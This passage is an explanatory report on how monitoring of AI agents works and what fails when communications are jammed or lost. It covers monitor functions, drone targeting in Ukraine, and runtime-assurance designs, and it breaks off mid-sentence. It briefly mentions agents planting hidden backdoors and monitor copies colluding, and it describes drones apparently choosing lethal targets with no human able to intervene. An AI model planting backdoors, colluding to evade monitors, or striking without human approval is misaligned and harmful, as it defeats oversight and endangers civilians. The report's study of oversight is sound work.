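# Monitoring AI agents that operate under jamming or with no communications link

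## What does remote monitoring of an AI agent do, and what stops when the link is lost?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions. Examples include a language model that edits a company's code and a drone that steers by its own camera. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of European law, describes such systems as working under "only limited or intermittent human oversight". A monitor is a person or component that checks an agent's actions and can block them, replace them or raise an alarm. Most monitors do this remotely, over a network.

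On a drone or other military platform, that network is a radio link, which can fail. An opponent can jam it by transmitting noise so that the receiver cannot pick out the signal. The aircraft can fly out of range or behind a hill. Its own side may switch off the transmitter to hide. Link loss means that an agent and its operators cannot exchange messages, whatever the cause. A weapon in that state may still be able to attack, as some drones in Ukraine do over the last part of their flight. But losing the link weakens monitoring, and affects some parts of it much more than others.

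### One action through a networked safeguard

A coding agent with access to a firm's database might class an old table as unused and propose to delete it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of agent research up to August 2026, separates what an onlooker would see as one step into three. The model only proposes the deletion. The software around the model (the "harness") applies the firm's policy to the proposal. The database service then separately checks permissions before anything changes.

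The monitor, which is part of the harness, reads the proposed deletion and gives it a suspicion score. The harness allows the deletion if the score is low and blocks it if the score is very high. If the score is in between, the harness defers the decision to a human and waits for the answer. Here, an engineer remembers that the payroll program reads that table once a month, and refuses the deletion. The harness records the proposal, the score and the refusal, and the firm can later use that record to retrain the agent or change its instructions.

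The score can come from a trusted or an untrusted monitor. A trusted monitor is simple enough, or well enough tested, that operators can rely on it when they cannot rely on the agent. It may be too simple to interpret what a more capable agent is doing, and *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), a survey of agent safety, rates trusted monitoring as only partly effective against subtle backdoors, which are hidden flaws that an agent plants in its work. The survey also describes untrusted monitoring, in which an isolated copy of the agent's own model does the checking, with details of the problem blacked out so that the two copies cannot collude. This copy can interpret more of the agent's behaviour, but operators have less reason to rely on it. A trusted monitor can run in a data centre or in an aircraft, because "trusted" refers to the evidence behind it and not to its location. In either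 place, it needs somewhere to send the cases it cannot settle.

Some networked safeguards flag problems without blocking anything. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system for watching its internal coding agents reviews sessions after they end and sends suspicious ones to people. This is reasonable where a firm can restore a file from backup, but it would be a poor arrangement for a munition, because a strike can't be undone.

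### Six functions of monitoring

The database example contains six functions: observing, judging, blocking, deferring, recording, and correcting the agent afterwards. Link loss treats them differently.

Some of the observing can move on board. The aircraft already carries cameras and flight sensors, and a second program on board can read them sooner than a ground station can. But that program would lack information that only the ground had, such as images from another drone or a report that friendly troops have moved. It may also have to use the same camera as the agent it checks. Zhu and Cai warn that, among software agents, a critic with the same misleading context as the agent is not an external verifier. The warning seems to apply at least as well to an aircraft with one camera.

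An onboard system can take over the human's judgements to the extent that someone can specify them in advance. It can check whether the aircraft is inside a permitted area by comparing numbers. Whether the vehicle ahead is an ambulance, or whether hitting it would still serve any purpose, depends on context that is much harder to put into code, so this part of judging is lost when the human is cut off.

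Blocking is the easiest monitoring function to move onto the aircraft. Software there can refuse a command faster than any radio message could arrive, provided that the designers have placed it between the agent and the controls. Runtime assurance depends on this arrangement. In this design, a verified monitor watches an unverified controller and takes over before the controller breaks a safety rule. Even with such software on board, a remote monitor cannot veto commands once the link is lost.

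When the link is lost, the monitor can no longer defer uncertain cases to a human, because nobody is on board. Suppose that a monitor rates 1,000 proposed actions, classifies 940 as plainly acceptable and 10 as plainly unacceptable, and normally passes the other 50 to a human. The designers must decide in advance what the agent does with those 50 after link loss. It can carry them all out, including every error the human would have caught, or drop them all, including every sound action the human would have approved. Otherwise, the designers must draw a finer line using the same monitor that could not tell the 50 apart.

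Without a link, the aircraft can still record its log on a memory chip for people to read later, provided it comes back. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its log, except for whatever it transmitted earlier.

Losing the link mainly delays later corrections to the agent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which halts or overrides single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers recalibrate, redesign or retrain a system, often using data gathered over days or weeks. An hour without contact does little harm to work on that timescale. But developers need records to work from, and if the logs are destroyed with the aircraft, the next batch may fly with the same fault.

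### Four kinds of link trouble

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines a lost link as an interruption or loss of the control link. It distinguishes the uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, from the downlink, which carries the aircraft's status back to the operator. The two can fail separately. An operator who loses only the uplink can see a mistake but can't stop it, while one who loses only the downlink can still send commands but has little idea whether the aircraft needs them.

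People often use "jamming" for several conditions that affect oversight in quite different ways. The table lists them separately, with one row for jammed navigation signals and another for spoofed ones. Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real.

| Condition | Can the operator see what the agent is doing? | Can the operator command it? | Does the agent have its true position? |
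|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed control link | Only if the downlink survives | Only if the uplink survives | Yes, unless navigation fails too |
| Jammed navigation signal | Yes | Yes | Not from satellites, and the fault usually shows |
| Spoofed navigation signal | Yes, but perhaps at a false position | Yes | No, and the error may go unnoticed |
| Deliberate radio silence | No | Perhaps, in one direction | Yes |
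| Slow or intermittent link | Late or in fragments | Late | Yes |

A drone whose control link is jammed is the clearest example of a lost link. *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming* (2026) counts wireless communication among the most fragile components of unmanned systems in real use. Small drones often share frequencies with Wi-Fi and other consumer devices, and interference can corrupt many of their messages or cut the link altogether. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), the aircraft may then hover, fly home or make a forced landing, depending on how its autopilot was configured. The last human decision in force is therefore one made before take-off. The FAA's definition of a lost link likewise assumes that the aircraft will carry out a planned manoeuvre, and the FAA's lost-link procedure requires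 flight termination if the link cannot be re-established. These rules are meant to keep civil aircraft from hurting anyone, and were never meant to cover what happens to a half-finished attack.

Satellite navigation can fail while the control link still works. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), explains that jamming stops receivers from locking onto satellites, while spoofing makes them compute a wrong position or time. Flight crews tend to notice jamming at once, but spoofing is harder to detect, so EASA considers it the greater safety risk. The bulletin concerns aircraft with crews, who can compare the satellite position with other instruments. A drone may have fewer ways to do so. Its operator still has a veto but may be looking at a marker in the wrong place on the map, and a monitor that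 forbids attacks outside a certain area would apply that rule to the wrong area. EASA also lists discarded data-link messages among the possible effects of false time, so a navigation fault can also disrupt communications.

A military force may choose radio silence, or emission control, which the U.S. Army's *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield* defines as the "selective and controlled use of electromagnetic, acoustic, or other emitters", partly to escape detection by enemy sensors. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes a dilemma in which a force can either make full use of its sensors, data links and command networks or give up some of that advantage to make itself harder to target. Unlike with jamming, commanders know when the silence will begin and can plan oversight around it. Receiving a signal also does not reveal the receiver to the enemy, so a silent aircraft may still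 receive an order to turn back, though it cannot confirm the order or send its operator the information that might show one is needed.

The slow or intermittent link may be the most deceptive of the four, because the operator's screen keeps updating. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), which deals with aircraft for urban passenger transport, warns that even a brief loss of synchronisation can cause unacceptable delays or gaps in control. An aircraft flying at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres during a two-second round trip, not counting the time the operator takes to decide. The operator appears to be in control but may be vetoing an action the aircraft has already taken.

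### Why waiting is harmless in an office

Deferral works when the answer comes back in time:

time to send the question + time for a human to decide + time to return the answer < time left before the agent must act

In an office, an agent has almost unlimited time to wait for a human's answer. Zhu and Cai describe open protocols that let a task pause, ask for input and resume where it stopped once the answer arrives. The old database table will still be there a few hours later. If the engineer makes a bad decision about code, a colleague can usually undo it through version control.

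An aircraft cannot pause while it waits for a human. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay up, and a hovering one drains its battery. Meanwhile, the target may leave or a civilian car may drive into view. The agent has to circle, fly home or carry on, and each option has drawbacks. How serious this is depends on the stage of the flight. Early on, there may be minutes to spare, and circling until contact returns only delays the decision. In the last seconds of an attack, a human may be too slow even over a perfect link. A slow link lengthens the time a human needs to intervene, and jamming removes any upper limit on that time. Some office agents, such as one that trades shares, face deadlines too, so the problem depends on whether the situation changes while the agent waits.

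### What a person needs in order to oversee

It would be unfair to compare a disconnected agent with a perfectly supervised one. Human oversight often works badly with every cable plugged in. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively only under four conditions:

- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
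- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation and of the available remedies;
- self-control, which includes being able to keep one's attention on the job;
- fitting intentions, which amount to wanting to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues give a broken stop button as an example of missing causal power, and the button on an operator's console does not work when the uplink is down. Losing the downlink removes most of the epistemic access. Complete link loss therefore removes two of the four conditions for effectiveness, and training or goodwill on the ground cannot restore them. Sterz and colleagues also tie effectiveness to moral responsibility, which on their account requires the first three conditions. An operator without a link therefore seems not to be responsible for what the agent does during that time, although whoever decided to launch it may well be. Gaube and colleagues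 warn about the opposite outcome, in which an organisation leaves a person responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so.

Self-control fails for more ordinary reasons. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. Gaube and colleagues also note that humans are poorly suited to long periods of passive watching. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) starts from the same four conditions and recommends making the work more meaningful and motivating, which may help with attention and intentions. Zhu and Cai add that requests for approval can come too often, be too technical, or arrive after the decision that mattered, and that people get used to clicking yes.

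Anthropic studied millions of interactions with its models, including its coding agent Claude Code. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often when something looked unusual, and the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and coding is very different from combat. If the pattern carries over, a large share of practical oversight begins with a question from the agent, and deferral is the function that link loss removes entirely.

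Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time human oversight may be infeasible for some systems, in their case groups of interacting agents, and suggest that guardrails put in place before deployment may have to help. Three such guardrails could be used for an armed agent without a link. An onboard monitor checks the agent's actions during the flight and can block or replace them. Engagement limits, which people set before launch, restrict where, when, against what or how often the weapon may be used. A default-to-abort rule forbids the agent to attack unless stated conditions are confirmed, so it does not attack in doubtful cases that would otherwise have gone to a human.

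## What do armed drones in Ukraine decide after the link is gone?

Russian and Ukrainian drones lose contact with their operators so often that both armies now use software to carry on an attack alone. How much that software decides varies a great deal, and news reports tend to call all of it "AI drones". It helps to keep three cases apart:

- Held lock: a human picks the target on the video feed, and the drone keeps steering at it after the signal goes.
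- Solo navigation: the drone finds its own way to a place that a human chose before launch.
- Area search: the drone looks over an area and picks something to attack from a class it has learned to recognise, such as trucks or fuel tanks.

One flight can combine them. A drone may navigate alone for an hour and then start searching.

Most of what the public knows about what these drones decide comes from people with a side in the war. Below, a claim is official if it comes from a government, its advisers or its serving soldiers, and a manufacturer's if it comes from a company that makes the equipment. It is independently observed only if a reporter or outside analyst saw direct evidence, such as wreckage or combat footage. Very few claims are independently observed, and even good footage rarely shows whether a person or the drone picked the target.

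### Holding a lock that a human set

A held lock starts when an operator sees a vehicle through the drone's camera and marks it on the screen. Software then follows the marked patch of the image from frame to frame and corrects the drone's course. If jamming cuts the video or command link, the drone keeps flying at whatever the software was following. This is a form of terminal guidance, meaning onboard steering to a target during the last part of an attack.

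Operators often need a drone to continue to its target on its own. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, told Business Insider in August 2026 that crews frequently lose the signal shortly before impact. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which relays the interview, describes a cause besides jamming: the US-built Hornet attack drone reaches its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can break the antenna's connection. The operator may therefore lose oversight of the drone as it begins its attack.

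For a long time the technology did not work very well. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) concluded that neither army had used AI drones at scale. Russia introduced machine vision on its Lancet-3 munition in mid to late 2023, and combat footage from January 2024 showed one locking onto an armoured vehicle, then veering off at the last moment into a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had spent almost two years testing similar drones still called the technology "raw" in May 2025. It had trouble with moving targets, and the cameras on small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through a live video feed, could not recognise a target 500 metres away.

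Ukraine was also buying relatively few AI-enhanced drones in that period. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews, reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds it built that year.

*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, Reuters, 29 November 2025) reported that Ukraine had rolled out dozens of these systems, with some going into thousands of drones. An official had already spoken of dozens of systems a year earlier, when, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, only a small proportion of the fleet used them. The growth therefore seems to have been in the number of drones using these systems rather than the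 number of systems. *New AI-Guided Drone System Helps Ukraine Bypass Russian Jamming* (Kohanets) reported that DoD Solution, a manufacturer in Lviv, claimed in December that its system could lock onto moving targets. Another manufacturer had admitted in May that this was a weakness.

Thousands of drones is still not many for a country that builds several million a year. But the journalist David Axe dates large-scale AI targeting to 2025 for FPV drones and 2026 for longer-range drones. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) calls the jamming problem largely solved. That may be too generous, but the scepticism of June 2025 appears to have been right at the time and out of date within about a year, at least about holding a lock on a target.

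The human's choice of target is also inexact. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that his system has a memory of objects such as cars and motorcycles, and that it will adjust to a car after he sets his mark from two or three kilometres away. This helps a pilot with a grainy picture, but it also means that the software makes part of the decision. If two vehicles are close together, the drone could attack the one the pilot did not intend.

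CSIS puts the success rate of drones at around 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% with it. The baseline is open to dispute. A Ukrainian official's estimate for most FPV units in 2024, in a *Reuters* report cited by Euromaidan Press, was 30 to 50%, and against that figure the gain would be closer to a doubling. CSIS also notes that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" and not at a specific point. These rates measure whether drones reached their targets, not whether the targets were the right ones. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Ukraine's government defence accelerator Brave1, told reporters in 2025 that the percentage of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). None of these sources gives the share of sorties that finish without a link.

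### Flying alone to a known place

Jamming blocks satellite navigation as well as the control link, and official Ukrainian sources say both sides have responded with stored maps. A downward-facing camera films the ground, and software works out the drone's position without any outside signal by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with satellite images loaded before launch. Ukraine's defence ministry describes this method for the country's longer-range drones in *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press). *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) relays a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence technology adviser, that Russia's Geran long-range drones now carry stored terrain images too.

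The best-known Ukrainian example is Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which trucks carried hidden drones close to Russian air bases. Ukraine's official account, reported in Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, is that some of the drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and activated their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* says only that AI tools probably assisted the operation. A bomber parked at a known airfield is also about as easy a target as a drone flying alone could have, because it is large and stationary, with few civilians nearby.

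Both sides use drones that can navigate on their own, but it is unclear how many drones can do this. Manufacturers make modest claims for the technology. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian defence company Fire Point, says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that her company compares camera images with a map to make the final correction towards a target, and that this helps during a prolonged loss of communication. She also insists that a human should make the final decision. It is hard to see how a human could do so on a flight that has lost its link, unless the final decision is the one to launch.

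### Searching an area and picking a target

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that no human had picked its exact target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the evidence The New York Times gathered. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The recovered drones had cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could read its terrain images and code, which they believed showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack. In their reconstruction, an operator sent the drone towards a particular gas station and left it to pick the final target there, perhaps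 propane tanks.

The missing antennas prove little by themselves, because a drone on a preprogrammed route would not need one either, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The code is better evidence, but its interpretation comes from the Ukrainian side. Reporters from The New York Times saw and photographed the wreckage of two other drones with the same type of computer, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in the photograph was its product. They did not publish photographs of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. That drone hit a wall on its way to the gas station, according to Kramer, who wrote the Times report, so the impact doesn't settle the question.

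Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, says that if the findings hold up, the strike is the first documented case of civilians dying in a Russian attack with this kind of drone. Headlines such as Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) left out that condition. The evidence is probably best described as an official finding supported by independent observation of matching hardware.

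That finding would not be surprising. Over a year earlier, the Institute for the Study of War relayed reports of a Russian drone that selected its own targets and could strike without an operator's authorisation. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day, in test groups of two to six. In autumn 2025, Beskrestnov showed the BBC an intercepted Russian drone that neither sent nor received signals. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* adds official Ukrainian descriptions of two Russian models, the V2U and the MS001, both built around the same Nvidia computer.

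Ukraine's own practice is less clear. Its stated position, according to Reuters, is that a human must make any decision to strike. But former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, with no deaths reported so far.

Accounts of the longer-range drones conflict. Axe (2026), in *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone*, describes Hornets that "autonomously hunt" for supply trucks as far as 100 miles (160 km) from the front. According to the defence ministry, an operator flies the drone to a designated grid square, then onboard systems take over, recognise military equipment and automatically put a tracking marker on it. If that is accurate, the drone searches an area for targets. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), soldiers of the Khartiia brigade said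 another drone, the Bumblebee, can work with or without a pilot. Zhluktenko, however, maintains that humans remain significantly involved in every system now in service, above all in choosing the target.

All of these people could be describing real flights, because the same software could propose a truck for an operator to confirm while the link holds and attack it without confirmation when the link fails. A video of the hit would look the same either way. Without independent access to the operator's side, nobody can tell how often Ukrainian drones search for and choose targets on their own.

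A drone that carries out a whole mission by itself is so far only a forecast. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, chief executive of the Ukrainian developer The Fourth Law, told the BBC that a soldier will press a button in an app and the drone will find the target, drop its explosives, assess the damage and fly home. He thought thousands of such systems could be in place by the end of 2026. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said at the time that no such system existed yet, though some devices already had parts of it.

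| Case | How common is it? | Who supplies the evidence? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held lock | Widespread on both sides | Soldiers; analysts who studied combat footage | Official, partly independently observed |
| Solo navigation | In use on both sides, extent unknown | Ukraine's defence ministry and its advisers; companies | Official and manufacturer's |
| Area search by Russian drones | Limited, apparently experimental | Ukrainian investigators; reporters who saw similar wreckage | Official, with hardware independently observed |
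| Area search by Ukrainian drones | Tests, with wider use disputed | Former defence minister; defence ministry | Official |
| Whole mission at the press of a button | Only claimed, as a forecast | The Fourth Law | Manufacturer's |

### How long nobody is watching

The unmonitored time is the distance that a drone covers without a link, divided by its speed. Suppose that an FPV drone loses its signal 500 metres from a vehicle and flies at 20 metres per second:

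500 m ÷ 20 m/s = 25 seconds

CSIS puts the average range at which onboard software recognises targets in combat at 1 km, and at up to 2 km in optimal conditions. A drone that lost its link at those distances would fly unwatched for 50 or 100 seconds. Now suppose that a longer-range drone flies to a target 160 km away, at 100 kilometres per hour, with no link at any point:

160 km ÷ 100 km/h = 1.6 hours

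That is 96 minutes, or about 230 times as long as the FPV drone's 25 seconds.

The speeds are round numbers, and 1.6 hours is an upper limit for a drone like the Hornet, probably far above its typical unmonitored time. The Hornet carries a Starlink terminal, and according to the defence ministry, the software takes over only near the target. If the link failed 5 km from the target, the drone would be unmonitored for 3 minutes. A drone with no antenna, like those recovered in Zaporizhzhia, has no remote oversight from launch to impact.

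A drone holding a lock on a target needs different oversight from one on a long solo flight, because the operator's approval becomes less reliable with time. Even in 25 seconds, a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 350 metres, and someone may walk into view. But the operator saw the actual target less than half a minute earlier, and artillery crews have long accepted a similar delay between firing and impact. Most of the oversight can happen before the link is lost, when the operator chooses the target. After that, the check that matters is whether the drone is still following the same object, which the Lancet that ended up in a pile of debris would have failed.

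After 1.6 hours, the operator's choice of target is no longer a sufficient basis for an attack. The convoy may have left the depot, and an ambulance may have parked in its place. The navigation software may also have matched the wrong bend in a river and taken the drone to a different depot. An onboard system would need to keep checking the drone's position, ideally with a sensor that wasn't used to estimate it. It would also need to track how long ago the attack was approved and check whether the scene on arrival still resembles the one the human approved. An expert interviewed by UNN says a system error on the way could turn a drone sent 200 km alone into a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

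The last comparison is even harder if the flight ends in an area search. No human has seen the particular truck or tank, so the onboard system can only compare it with a category.

### Keeping the operator connected

Some units avoid losing the link to jamming by using fibre-optic drones, which unspool a thin glass fibre as they fly. The fibre carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Because this link uses no radio signal, jammers cannot block it, and the pilot can watch the target and turn the drone away until the last moment. The video is also preserved because it has already reached the ground when the drone explodes.

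Fibre-optic drones use an old idea, since wire-guided munitions have existed for decades. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian forces began causing serious trouble with them in mid-2024, and both armies turned to them when machine vision proved slow to mature. The drones were precise, resistant to jamming and simple enough to build in large numbers. According to a Pulitzer Center account, Russian factories mass-produced them, and Russia adopted them much earlier than Ukraine did. By 2025 a Ukrainian drone battalion had its own fibre-optic workshop.

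The limits of fibre-optic control are mostly physical. The drone has to carry all of its cable, and every extra kilometre adds weight that could have been explosives or battery. If the fibre catches on a tree or snaps, the operator loses the link and may have no radio to fall back on. Fibre does not work for a flight of 160 km.

Over longer distances, both armies try to maintain the signal in other ways. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes a visit to a regiment that pairs two of its attack drones with reconnaissance aircraft, which spot targets and repeat the radio signal. The regiment's larger Zozulia drone flies by satellite internet, with an operator who could be anywhere in Ukraine. One crew member told Farrell that the new drones "don't lose signal", which is more optimistic than Zhluktenko's account of steep dives.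 *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russia has put cameras and mesh networks, in which drones pass signals to one another, on the long-range drones it sends against Kyiv. Each of these methods extends the human's view but adds a relay or an antenna that can fail.

Small FPV drones normally have a human pilot watching the screen, but a working link does not guarantee that the pilot has good intentions. Moroziuk also describes familiar footage of these drones stalking soldiers and vehicles along the front, and civilians on their way to work.

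### Worries about misidentification, and the missing monitor

The clearest example of restraint in the public record comes from DevDroid, a Ukrainian company that makes remotely controlled machine guns that use AI to detect and track people. Vadym, who gave the BBC only his first name, said the company leaves out automatic firing because the software may fail to tell Ukrainian soldiers from Russian ones, who may be wearing the same uniform. "We can enable it," he added, once ground forces have given enough feedback to show when it is safe. Apparently, the guns could already fire by themselves, and only the company's decision prevents it.

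People who work with drones have similar fears. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, sources describe many Ukrainians, and even Russians, as wary of autonomous weapons if false positives could lead to friendly fire. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces also complains in the article that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets in battlefield tests that human pilots could spot. Missing a tank wastes a drone, but a developer who lowers the detection threshold to catch more tanks will usually get more false matches too, and those may kill friendly crews.

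Russian forces also try to cause errors. Crews have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes, and after Spiderweb they repainted aircraft and put tyres on them so that they would look less like the stored images. Myronenko told the BBC that a human should make the final decision when soldiers want to surrender. That is reasonable, but it does not explain what a drone should do when no human can answer.

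The defence ministry says its onboard software distinguishes real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, and marks a target only after recognising it as valid. Ukraine's account of Spiderweb implies a similar check, since the warheads activated on detecting a target. These checks appear to be part of the same system that carries out the attack. They seem meant mainly to avoid wasting warheads, and software that rejects decoys will not necessarily reject a civilian lorry.

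None of the public reporting cited here on either army describes a separate onboard monitor that can veto an attack, or a rule that makes a drone abort an attack if there is doubt after the link is lost. This is weak evidence that neither exists. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software so that the enemy can't copy it, as CSIS notes, and an army has good reason not to reveal when its drones will abort an attack.

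Cost and weight constraints suggest, however, that such monitors are rare. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* names hardware as the barrier to full autonomy, and developers told Euromaidan Press that they fit their models onto small, cheap boards such as the Raspberry Pi because more computing power adds weight and drains the battery. A Hornet costs about $5,000, and a successful attack destroys it. A second computer or camera used only to block attacks would compete for money and weight with the parts that help the drone hit its target.

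## How does a monitor carried on board work?

The cheap attack drones in Ukraine apparently carry no separate monitor, but engineers have fitted monitors to other aircraft for more than a decade. Many of these use the Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance with three components. An advanced controller flies the aircraft, and it may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify. A thoroughly checked fallback controller can do only something basic, such as brake, hover or turn back. A decision module reads the aircraft's position and speed at short intervals and selects which controller steers. On an armed drone, the AI agent would be the advanced controller and the decision module would be the monitor.

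With this design, engineers don't have to prove that the agent behaves well. In *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023), safety researcher Mark Mote describes wrapping a potentially unsafe system in something that guarantees safety, without knowing anything about what is inside. In the same article, Kerianne Hobbs of the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) describes a newer method, in which the monitor looks for the safe command closest to the agent's own instead of switching controllers. At the edge of a permitted area, a switching monitor might turn the drone around, while the newer one might bend its path along the edge. The newer method interferes less but has to solve a harder problem in flight, which probably makes it harder to verify.

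### Handing over in time

A monitor has to hand control of the drone to the fallback early enough for the fallback to keep the drone inside its boundary.

To state this exactly, let S be the safe set, meaning all the states that satisfy the safety rule, such as every position inside a permitted area. Let R be the recoverable set, meaning the states from which the fallback, if it took over at once, could keep the system in S from then on. R is smaller than S. A drone one metre inside the boundary and flying outward at full speed is still in S, but no fallback can save it. If τ (tau) is the longest time before the fallback could take effect, the rule is:

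leave the agent in control only if every state it could reach within τ is in R; otherwise, hand over now

*Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by de Niza, Andersson and Moreno, gives a closely related definition. A state is enforceable if at least one available command leads from it to another enforceable state, so the system can always stay in enforceable states. The paper's monitor, called an enforcer, sits between the agent and the motors. It passes on any command that keeps the drone in an enforceable state and replaces any other command with one that does.

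Suppose a vehicle is heading straight for a boundary at its top speed of 20 m/s. It can brake at 4 m/s², and 0.5 seconds may pass before the brakes respond, counting both the gap between checks and the time the command takes to act. Suppose also that the monitor has the vehicle's exact position, which it often would not under jamming.

distance during the delay: 20 m/s × 0.5 s = 10 m

distance while braking: (20 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 4 m/s²) = 50 m

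total: 10 m + 50 m = 60 m

The monitor must therefore act at least 60 m from the boundary. If it acts later, the fallback brakes just as hard but the vehicle still crosses:

| Distance from the boundary when the monitor acts | Speed at the boundary | Where the vehicle stops |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0 | At the boundary |
| 50 m | About 9 m/s | 10 m beyond it |
| 30 m | About 15 m/s | 30 m beyond it |
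| 0 m | 20 m/s | 60 m beyond it |

The margin grows quickly with speed. At 40 m/s the same vehicle would need 220 m. The 60 m figure also holds only if 20 m/s is the top speed. If the agent could accelerate at 4 m/s² during the half-second delay, the vehicle would reach 22 m/s and need about 71 m. The monitor has to allow for the worst command the agent could give before the next check, even if the agent is flying sensibly now.

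A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so its fallback controller has to turn it. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, describes a circular airspace in which the untrusted controller flies in an inner circle surrounded by a warning ring. When the aircraft enters the ring, the fallback turns it to face the centre and then flies it straight there. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance flown between two checks plus twice the turning radius. This allowance is generous, but the fallback always turns the same way, so an aircraft flying along the edge may have to swing outward before it comes back. A drone that flies at 20 m/s and turns at about 29 degrees per second has a turning radius of 40 m. With half a second between checks, the ring would have to be at least 90 m wide.

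The inner circle also needs a minimum size. If it is too small, its centre can lie inside the aircraft's turning circle, and the aircraft would go round without ever facing the centre. This method therefore cannot safely hold a fast drone in a very small area, however good its monitor is.

### What NASA's framework proves

Slagel and colleagues, who work at NASA, used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They proved a general result about Simplex systems, so that the designer of a particular aircraft has to establish only three things:

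1. At the start, the system is safe, and either the monitor's condition for leaving the agent in control holds or the fallback is ready to take over.
2. From any safe state, whatever the agent does between checks, the system stays safe and one of those two conditions still holds.
3. Once the fallback takes over, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the system is safe on every run. Only the second condition depends on the agent, and only on its physical limits, such as its maximum speed. A developer could replace the neural network and the proof would still hold, as long as the aircraft obeyed those limits.

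Designers also learn from the work how often the monitor must check its sensors. In one example, a drone follows another and must not get too close. While proving this example safe, Slagel and colleagues found that the interval between checks must not exceed the time the follower needs to brake from its maximum to its minimum speed. For a vehicle that brakes from 20 m/s to a stop at 4 m/s², the limit would be 5 seconds. That is easy to meet, but a designer who relied on test flights might have missed the requirement.

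The proof applies to a set of equations that an aircraft may not match. If damage or wet ground halved the braking in the 60 m example, the vehicle would need 110 m, and even a correctly programmed monitor would act too late. Slagel and colleagues also leave aside the many difficulties of putting runtime assurance into industrial systems.

A second version of the framework lets the agent regain control, but only in states where the monitor would have left it in control anyway. Without this, one alarm would end the mission. However, if control keeps returning to an agent with a faulty map, a drone without a link might head for the same boundary ten times and be turned back each time. A ground operator would probably notice the pattern and end the flight, but a monitor that checks only position and speed would treat each approach as new unless its designers had programmed it to count them.

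### Checking the fallback during the flight

Classic Simplex requires a fallback that engineers have proved safe in advance. For aircraft with complicated dynamics, there is no direct way to construct one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by having the decision module check each of the fallback's plans during operation. At every step:

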